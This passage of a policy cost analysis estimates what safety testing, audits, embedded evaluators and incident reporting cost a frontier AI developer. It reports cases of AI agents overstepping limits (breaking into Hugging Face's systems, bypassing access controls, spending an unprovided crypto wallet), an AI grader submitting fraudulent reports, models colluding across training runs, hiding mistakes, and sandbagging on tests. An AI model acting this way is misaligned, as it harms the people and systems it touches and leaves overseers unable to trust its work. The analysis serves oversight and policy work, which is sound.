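Developers often run these steps in parallel, but their order shows why the cost of testing depends so much on how capable a model is. A company two years behind the leaders can often stop after the first comparison. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to compare it with, so that developer is the most likely to need the expensive studies.

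### Automated question sets

In the cheapest tests, software asks the model a set of questions and grades its answers. The main cost is the computing power the model uses to answer. One example is HELM, a 2022 Stanford test suite with 42 scenarios. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), puts the cost of HELM at $85 to $10,926 per model for models that Stanford reached through paid interfaces.

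Later researchers cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. A safety test, however, is meant to show whether one model has crossed a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may begin with part of a question set and run the rest if the first scores come close to a level of concern. This approach therefore saves the most computing on models that score well below that level.

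### Long agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works alone over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, so running the model costs much more than it does for test questions.

The most widely quoted price for testing comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt and about $4,400 per model, based on model providers' per-token prices on 24 September 2025.

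The $40,000 figure is a limited guide to the cost of safety testing because none of the nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, was designed to measure dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for later. The figure also excludes labor. They estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before their software existed, and they describe building the system that runs hundreds of virtual machines at once as a significant engineering project.

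*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar total of about $46,000 for 242 full benchmark runs. This total is the sum of the leaderboard's own cost records after more runs had been added, so it confirms the arithmetic but is not a second measurement, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction.

The last three benchmarks in this table are closer to what safety frameworks cover, because they are relevant to whether a model can automate AI research. The figures are from Hugging Face.

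| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web searches and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research engineering problems | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

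Testing costs vary widely with the model, the software around it and the number of tokens it may use. Spending more does not reliably produce better results. On one web navigation benchmark, one setup cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%.

Testing human experts for comparison can cost far more than running the model. RE-Bench includes 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for comparison with models' scores. At an assumed $150 an hour, 568 hours of expert time would cost about $85,000, roughly 100 times the cost of the most expensive single model run. This is a fixed cost, because developers can reuse the human results for later models.

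### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful prices for this kind of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

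The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with its cyber safeguards turned off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its fastest run cost about $50 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*).

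Twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000, which any frontier developer can afford. Building the range cost far more. Faisal reports that experts spent five months on it. If four of them worked full time at $300,000 a year, their pay alone came to $500,000, enough for nearly 3,000 runs. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for some time, but both models solved it on their first attempt. If every new model solves the range, AISI can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so it will need a harder one.

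Using models may get cheaper each year, but writing tests that remain difficult probably won't. An estimate that multiplies the price of a run by the number of runs leaves out this recurring expense.

### Red-teaming by experts

Automated tests find only the problems that their designers anticipated. In expert red-teaming, people who know a dangerous field spend days or weeks trying to get harmful help from the model, changing their approach as they learn what works. The cost depends on their hours and rates, and virologists and offensive security specialists have other well-paid work available.

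Few prices are published, so an estimate has to start from hours of work. A small testing exercise of 1,000 hours at $150 an hour would cost $150,000 per model, and a large one of 10,000 hours at $300 an hour would cost $3 million. Either would have satisfied the 2023 White House pledge, as long as outsiders took part.

### Uplift studies and laboratory trials

An uplift study tests whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task. The main costs are recruiting participants, including a control group, and paying them for their time.

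Studies done on computers are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of biology novices. Ten people without a science background worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically completed one longer task each. If the first ten worked half time at $50 an hour, their pay came to nearly $90,000. A total of about $250,000 seems plausible once the second group, task design and expert grading are included.

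Laboratory trials cost several times more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted steps that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. They worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which is equipped for moderately hazardous biological material, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

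The paper's design allows a rough price:

- Participants: 153 × 39 × 4 is 23,868 hours if everyone attended every session. At $25 an hour, that costs about $0.6 million.
- Staff: eight people for six months, at $200,000 a year each, cost $0.8 million.
- Laboratory and materials: an assumed $0.4 million.

The total is about $1.8 million. The participant numbers and hours come from Hong and colleagues, but the other inputs are assumptions, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

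Although this study was large, it only partly answered its main question. Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, and chance could easily explain the difference. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later statistical analysis estimated that a model raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean a model reduces success, to 2.62.

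So few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect. The usual formula for the size of each group is

*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement with a one-sided 5% test. Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 250 people, or 500 in all. If costs rise in proportion to participants, the $1.8 million study becomes a $5.9 million one. A law that required studies of a stated precision could therefore cost much more than one that simply required "an uplift study".

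### Tests of safeguards and the risk report

When a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep users from accessing it. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around the model's refusals. Automated attackers can try many of these for the price of the model usage. Human attackers find more inventive ones and charge by the hour or per jailbreak found.

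OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts risky ones. The calculation still shows why developers have to test all their safeguards together, which takes more work than measuring refusals.

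The last stage is writing the risk report, in which staff explain why they chose each threshold, how uncertain the results are and what the tests may have missed. Most of the cost is senior employees' time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, which requires additional staff. Preparing a version for publication is a separate cost that falls under written disclosure.

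### Which figures are list prices

Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 and AISI's $85 are based on the list prices per token that outside customers pay. Zero Energy's $168 is probably based on list prices too, since AISI used advertised prices in its earlier comparison. A developer testing its own model pays for chips and electricity but not its own profit margin.

When computing power is short, testing may cost a developer close to the list price, because it loses the revenue it could have earned by selling the same capacity to customers, minus the small expense of serving them. If the developer has spare capacity, testing costs little more than the electricity.

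The list price also depends heavily on which developer's model is tested. The 70-fold price gap between Opus and DeepSeek was for the same number of tokens on the same range. Applying a published cost per run to another developer requires adjusting for the price of its model.

### Outside testers before release

Developers already let outsiders test some models, but often for only a few days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest access periods it describes are more than 20 business days.

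Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testers. At the first, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, but they get little background information. The second adds substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal workings. The third gives testers comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further.

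Each higher level of access takes more of the developer's staff time, for building secure connections, vetting testers and answering their questions. Longer tests occupy staff for longer and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to reduce this burden. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the burden, since companies often commission such tests voluntarily. That is good evidence for the brief, shallow access that companies have chosen, but much weaker evidence for the third level, which they have mostly avoided.

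### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would go beyond testing one model to examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

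The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly conclusions about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of company-wide risk | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
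| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider check of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The executive summary gives no price or head count for any level. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between, because a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days. Paying for such an audit would be more like paying for a permanent contract than for a yearly visit. Nobody can price the top two levels yet, because they depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop.

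Several of the authors work for organizations that assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their organizations could gain from a requirement that developers buy more assessments.

The yearly Illinois audit is much narrower than an AAL-2 audit, because it mainly checks compliance and requires no new tests of the model. The proposal also covers social harms, such as users becoming addicted to AI, that the state laws leave out. The price of an AAL-2 audit would therefore overstate the cost of the Illinois law, probably by a wide margin.

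### California's embedded evaluators

California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would go beyond a yearly audit. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign large frontier developers embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside the company with continuing access to its models and records. Frontier developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

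The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, replacing SB 53's revenue test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, points out that it would also lower the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. Both changes could cover companies that the present law regulates lightly.

The rule on internal use may add costs even for a developer that already tests its releases. The developer would have to run extra tests on models it never releases. It would also have to test other models earlier, possibly on versions that will still change, because companies often use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for applying one version's test results to the next are not yet reliable, so the developer might have to repeat some tests before release.

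AB 1 is only a bill, and federal law could block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's testing proposals. An estimate of the cost of current law should exclude AB 1's costs and show them separately.

### The shortage of auditors, and who pays them

Few people have the technical skill to audit a frontier developer, and many of those who do already work for one. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly without losing quality as one of the most urgent challenges. Ziosi similarly concludes that California will need a stronger evaluation ecosystem to check what companies tell it.

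If each of the eight leading developers needs ten auditors for half the year and ten embedded evaluators for all of it, together they need the equivalent of 120 full-time specialists. That is a large number for a field this young, though it would be small for an accounting firm. The six companies that signed the White House accord all have to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026.

The shortage of auditors means they can charge more, and developers may have to wait for one or accept one with less experience. Safeguards for auditors' independence reduce the supply further. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms, which would keep some of the best-qualified candidates out of auditing for a time. If auditors come from developers' own safety teams, the developers also lose the safety work those people would have done, a loss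 that audit fees don't include.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Such standards should make qualified auditors easier to find, but they may exclude some of the people now doing the work.

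Under the Illinois law, the developer pays its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. This keeps the cost off the public budget but gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose these financial relationships and researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies.

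When a government institute such as AISI does the testing, taxpayers cover most of the cost and the developer mainly contributes staff time. AB 1 would have the state choose the evaluators, so developers could not pick lenient ones. It is unclear from Bauer-Kahan's summary who would pay the evaluators. The state could charge developers a fee, as New York and Illinois already do to cover part of their agencies' running costs. Whether developers or taxpayers pay changes developers' costs but not the total cost to society.

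### How cheap testing goes wrong

A developer can spend much less on testing and still publish a report that looks complete, but it often saves that money by skipping work that would have revealed a dangerous capability.

The most basic failure is under-elicitation, in which testers don't draw out everything a model can do because they give it poor instructions, too few tokens or the wrong tools. A model may also look incapable because it has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some train them further in the dangerous skill. Preparing these versions and protecting them from theft both cost money.

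Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack with probability *p* on each run, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% success rate, one run misses the capability 95% of the time, and ten runs miss it 60% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At Zero Energy's $168 per run, 59 runs cost about $9,900.

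Repeating ordinary benchmarks also raises costs, but it shows how consistently an agent succeeds. Hugging Face estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites an agent that scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. That stricter measure is useful for a customer who needs a reliable product. But an attacker may need only one success, so a safety test should count any success, even if the agent fails on other runs.

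Rushed schedules limit the parts of testing that more money can't speed up. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked from late June to late August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A company that releases four models a year can't finish such a trial for each one without delaying its release, so it has to rely on a study of an older model and argue that the new one is similar. That argument is weakest after a large jump in capability, when a new trial would be most useful. Outside testers given less than a week mostly run existing tests, because they have no time to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

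A model that can tell a test from real use could also undermine the test, either by behaving more safely during it or by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers then have to build more realistic tests, compare results from different methods and read the records of what the model did, because adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. The Forum expects this problem to grow and hopes that better tools for examining a model's internal workings will help.

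Agents already exploit tests in simpler ways. When Kapoor and colleagues used AI to review their records, they found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problem. They also found that one setup had leaked data, so they had to throw out results they had already paid for.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Testing strong agents therefore requires secure containment, a cost that the published prices per run don't include.

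### Company A's testing bill

Company A has $68 billion in yearly revenue and releases four frontier models a year. The low case is a lean program that still covers every stage, with auditors and outside testers costing $2,000 a day. The high case is a thorough program in a market where specialists are scarce, with auditors and outside testers costing $4,000 a day.

For agent tasks, the low case adds three published costs for each model:

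- The leaderboard's $4,400 per model, repeated eight times, comes to about $36,000.
- AISI's full set of 96 cyber tasks, with an assumed five attempts at up to 50 million tokens each, comes to about $20,000 at the Opus price.
- Ten runs on each of five cyber ranges, at $168 per run, come to about $8,000.

The sum is about $65,000 per model. The high case tests ten versions of each model, including early and low-refusal versions.

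| Item | Low case | Cost per year | High case | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | $10,000 per model | $0.04 million | Ten versions of each model | $0.40 million |
| Agent tasks | $65,000 per model | $0.26 million | Ten versions of each model | $2.60 million |
| Expert red-teaming | 1,000 hours per model at $150 | $0.60 million | 10,000 hours per model at $300 | $12.00 million |
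| Computer-based uplift studies | One at $250,000 | $0.25 million | Four at $500,000 | $2.00 million |
| Laboratory trial | One $1.8 million trial, shared by three developers | $0.60 million | One trial with 500 people | $5.90 million |
| Safeguard tests | 1,000 hours at $150 and $100,000 of model usage per model | $1.00 million | 5,000 hours at $300 and $500,000 of model usage per model | $8.00 million |
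| Own staff, including risk reports | 20 people at $500,000 | $10.00 million | 60 people at $1 million | $60.00 million |
| Outside testers | Two teams of five for five days per model | $0.40 million | Four teams of eight for 20 days per model | $10.24 million |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Four people for 60 days | $0.48 million | Ten people for 120 days | $4.80 million |
| Total | | $13.63 million | | $105.94 million |

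The earlier guess of $40 million falls between the two totals. The high case is only 0.16% of A's revenue, and the low case is 0.02%.

Staff make up 73% of the low total and 57% of the high one, so data on the size and pay of real testing teams would improve the estimate more than better prices per run would. Model usage is only about 5% of either total, so whether A pays list price or a third of it hardly affects the totals.

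Releasing one more model would cost A about $0.6 million in the low case and $8.8 million in the high case, assuming A needs no more staff. These figures exclude revenue lost while the tests run.

Subtracting what Company A already does voluntarily removes most of this cost. Company A resembles the five leading developers with complete frameworks, and the enacted state laws require no testing beyond what those developers already promise. Only the Illinois audit adds to A's costs. In the low case, A already has an auditor for its safety controls, so the law adds only the compliance review, at a quarter of the audit's price. In the high case, A would not have hired an auditor without the law, so the audit's full price counts.

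| | Gross cost | Already done by choice | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, low case | $13.15 million | $13.15 million | $0 |
| Audit, low case | $0.48 million | $0.36 million | $0.12 million |
| Testing, high case | $101.14 million | $101.14 million | $0 |
| Audit, high case | $4.80 million | $0 | $4.80 million |

The incremental cost is therefore between $0.12 million and $4.8 million a year from 2028, and close to zero before then. A rival that did no testing might not have to pay the full $14 million to $106 million. It could comply with SB 53 by promising a much smaller testing program than A's and carrying it out. The EU requires developers to evaluate models, including with adversarial tests, so the rival would have less freedom to limit its testing there.

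AB 1 would change the result more than any enacted state law. Suppose A hosts two evaluators in the low case and ten in the high case, and assigns one employee to support every two of them. Hosting then costs A between $0.5 million and $5 million a year. If A also has to pay the evaluators, and each costs as much per year as one of its own staff, the total rises to between $1.5 million and $15 million. Each internal model that A would not otherwise have tested adds as much as $8.8 million.

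## The cost of incident reporting and written disclosure

Most of the cost of reporting an incident comes before the developer files the report, when staff have to notice the event, find out what the model did and decide whether the law covers it. Estimates will therefore range from very low, if they cover only the form, to very high, if they include the whole monitoring operation. Regular disclosures raise the same problem, since a summary of test results costs little to write once the developer has run the tests.

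### From an event to a filed report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one large developer complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

Reporting an incident starts with detecting it. OpenAI may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Automated monitoring is probably the most expensive of these, because AI agents produce far more text than people can read. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and all of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

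Staff then judge how serious the event is and whether a law requires a report. OpenAI's internal definition of a safety incident is broader than the legal ones, so its staff also examine events they don't have to report.

If the event meets California's definition, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to file a report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers file through a confidential state portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They may amend the report if they learn more, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The first report can therefore be short and filed before the investigation is finished.

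The investigation establishes the cause, extent and effects of the incident, and can easily continue past the deadline. Afterwards, the developer may have to revise its published documents, including its safety framework. OpenAI lists a serious incident as one reason to update the report on a model covered by EU law.

Much of the writing is required whether or not an incident occurs. Large developers must report on each new model and, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes, review their safety framework every year. They must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

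### The official estimate of 333 hours

The main official cost estimate for frontier developers comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rule covered any US company or person that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planning to do either within six months.

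Each company would have emailed BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, protection of model weights and red-teaming results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 burden hours a year for all the companies together, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It published no hours per company and no cost in dollars. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company.

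BIS thought the rule might cover up to 15 companies, so its estimate of 5,000 hours in total implies an average of at least 333 hours per company. If only eight companies had to report, the average would be 625 hours, and with five it would be 1,000. BIS had some experience to draw on from a pilot survey it ran earlier that year, according to its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but it did not explain in the proposal how it arrived at 5,000.

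The rule appears never to have taken effect. It would have carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule, so nobody has been able to compare the 5,000 hours with the time companies actually spent.

The estimate also covers only regular disclosure, not incidents, at about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time. That seems a reasonable guess for something like California's quarterly summaries, but it is almost no help in estimating the cost of handling a break-in by a company's own agents.

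### Whether 333 hours is too low

According to Rinehart, three trade groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told BIS that 5,000 hours significantly understated the burden. These groups have good access to companies that would have had to comply, but they also have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, told a trade publication that companies could face costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Pundi X does not develop frontier models, so Wan had no direct experience of the work. At a lawyer's wage of about $100 an hour, even the lower figure would pay for 5,700 hours at one company, more than BIS expected the whole industry to spend.

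Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, wrote that the reporting duty required little of developers beyond "an e-mail or two" every few months. That description leaves out the work of answering follow-up questions, which Bullock discusses elsewhere in the article.

The developers' own comments are more useful. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly and to allow more time for answers. OpenAI asked for standardized questions limited to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself. They would probably have said so if the cost were a serious burden, although a company that wants to appear responsible has reasons not to complain.

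Rinehart tried a different method in March 2025. He asked three language models to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and to estimate the hours needed in the first year:

| Source | Hours in the first year | Compared with 333 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | 16% lower |
| Official estimate, divided among 15 companies | 333 | |
| Grok | 380 | 14% higher |
| Claude | 1,140 | 242% higher |

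Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low. His results for this rule are weak support for that conclusion, because two of the three models' estimates were within about 16% of the official figure, and one of those was below it. His results for two California privacy rules are stronger evidence, since the estimates from Claude and Grok were much higher than those of the state's economists.

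These estimates aren't measurements, because they came from prompting AI models that had no time sheets from companies that had done the work. The models may simply have reproduced what people usually write about compliance. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". The models' answers to the same task differed fourfold, which shows how uncertain the number is but not which answer is closest.

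The number of companies matters just as much. If four or five companies have to report, the official total of 5,000 hours works out to between 1,000 and 1,250 hours each, which is consistent with Claude's figure of 1,140.

Federal agencies' estimates of burden hours are often unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018. Rinehart reports that in 76 of them the agency had not converted the hours into dollars, a step BIS later omitted too. One agency underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, while another overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgment, and hardly anyone checked the results afterwards. Because the errors ran in both directions, they justify using a wide range but not assuming that 333 is too low.

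### What a mandatory cyber-incident report costs

A second official estimate comes from cybersecurity and covers incident reporting. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, would require organizations in sectors such as energy and health care to report cyberattacks and ransom payments.

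CISA expected 316,244 organizations to file 210,525 reports over 11 years. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*, it put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. Simple division gives the unit costs:

| | Industry | Government | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 11 years | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
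| Per report | $6,650 | $5,700 | $12,350 |
| Per covered organization per year | $402 | $345 | $747 |

Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* gives the total cost of compliance as about $1.4 billion, which is correct for industry but leaves out the government's share. With that share included, the total is $2.6 billion. Discounting future costs at 2% a year lowers it to $2.4 billion, or about $245 million a year.

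The $6,650 covers more than writing one report. CISA's list of costs also includes learning the rule and keeping records, according to CRN's *CISA*. The figure is the total cost divided by the number of reports filed, so it includes what organizations that never have an incident spend on learning the rule.

However, a frontier developer's report may cost more than average. CISA classed 98% of the covered organizations as small, and many of their incidents would be familiar kinds of attack. Explaining why an AI agent broke into another company's system requires rarer skills. Because these two errors partly offset each other, $6,650 is a usable but rough estimate for one filing.

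The comparison fails on volume because a large AI developer has to examine many more events than a covered organization reports. By CISA's figures, a covered organization files about one report every 16 years on average. Cybersecurity Dive equates the total with reports from two-thirds of covered organizations, but the count includes follow-ups and repeat reports, so fewer organizations would file.

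The estimate is also untested. CISA still hadn't finished the rule in spring 2026, when a partial government shutdown led it to postpone public meetings, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

### How many incidents a large developer has

OpenAI has published the best evidence on the volume of incident reports. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model ignored instructions or did something its developers had not authorized and would not have wanted. Forlini reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October.

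The cases vary a great deal in seriousness:

- A model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI marked this case as critical.
- A model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used it to pay for something it needed for a task.
- An AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.
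- Models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
- Models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data during training.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's voluntary process for reporting incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, take longer.

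The earliest of the 19 cases dates from either October 2025 or January 2026, depending on which news account is right, and the latest from 6 October 2026. That is a rate of 19 to 25 cases a year. The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI can publish only what it has noticed. Across the industry, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which also involved some deception.

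Very few of these cases would legally count as critical safety incidents. According to the state, even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI called its most severe case of this kind, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most categories on California's list require death, injury or damage on a very large scale. A developer could therefore examine 25 cases in a year without having to report any of them.

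### Company A's reporting bill

The cost of Company A's regular paperwork can be calculated from the official figure of 333 hours or Claude's figure of 1,140. Rinehart notes that California's economists used a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers when they assessed the state's privacy rules. The market rates he gives include $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for contract software engineers. The table uses the $395 rate as a proxy for outside help, though a large law firm could charge much more.

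| | At $100 an hour | At $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours | $33,300 | $131,535 |
| 1,140 hours | $114,000 | $450,300 |

The $100 hourly wage is too low for a frontier developer. It leaves out benefits and overhead, and Company A's testing staff cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year each, or $250 to $500 an hour. Wan's range of $570,000 to $815,500 looks less extreme at market rates. It equals 1,140 hours at $500 to $715 an hour, rates a company might well pay if it sent all the work to outside lawyers.

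Investigating an incident costs more than reporting it. The only published measure of effort comes from the Hugging Face case. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records, according to Globaia. At the rates of $2,000 to $4,000 a day used earlier for outside testers, those 18 person-days would cost $36,000 to $72,000. OpenAI's own staff must have spent far longer containing the attack, repairing systems and notifying the affected organizations.

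The estimate below assumes that Company A has 25 cases of misbehavior a year, one of them major. The high estimate adds 75 false alarms that staff must rule out. Inputs that don't come from the sources already named are assumptions.

| Item | Low case | Cost per year | High case | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular filings | 333 hours at $100 | $0.03 million | 1,140 hours at $395 | $0.45 million |
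| Published model reports | Four at $50,000 | $0.20 million | Four at $100,000 | $0.40 million |
| Deciding what is reportable | 25 cases, 12 hours each at $100 | $0.03 million | 100 cases, 20 hours each at $395 | $0.79 million |
| Incident filings | None | $0 | Five incidents in three states, at $6,650 per filing | $0.10 million |
| Ordinary investigations | 25 cases, 80 hours each at $250 | $0.50 million | 25 cases, 320 hours each at $500 | $4.00 million |
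| One major investigation | 1,600 staff hours at $250, plus outsiders | $0.44 million | 25,000 staff hours at $500, plus outsiders | $12.57 million |
| Monitoring staff | 10 people at $500,000 | $5.00 million | 40 people at $1 million | $40.00 million |
| Total | | $6.20 million | | $58.31 million |

The first four rows, which cover the paperwork and the legal decisions, make up about 4% of the low total and 3% of the high one. Doubling the official burden hours would barely change either total. The totals leave out the cost of computing power for automated monitors, which could be large. If monitors use 1% as much computing power as the agents they monitor, a company that spends $1 billion running agents would spend another $10 million on monitoring.

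The law added only part of this cost. Company A already published model reports, and it would have monitored its agents and investigated break-ins without the law, since an agent that steals passwords or falsifies results endangers the company itself. The low case therefore counts only the regular filings and the decisions about what to report. The high case also counts the incident filings and 10% of the investigation costs, because a deadline and the threat of a fine make companies investigate faster and keep better records.

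| | Gross cost | Already done by choice | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings and decisions, low case | $0.06 million | $0 | $0.06 million |
| Model reports, low case | $0.20 million | $0.20 million | $0 |
| Investigation and monitoring, low case | $5.94 million | $5.94 million | $0 |
| Filings and decisions, high case | $1.34 million | $0 | $1.34 million |
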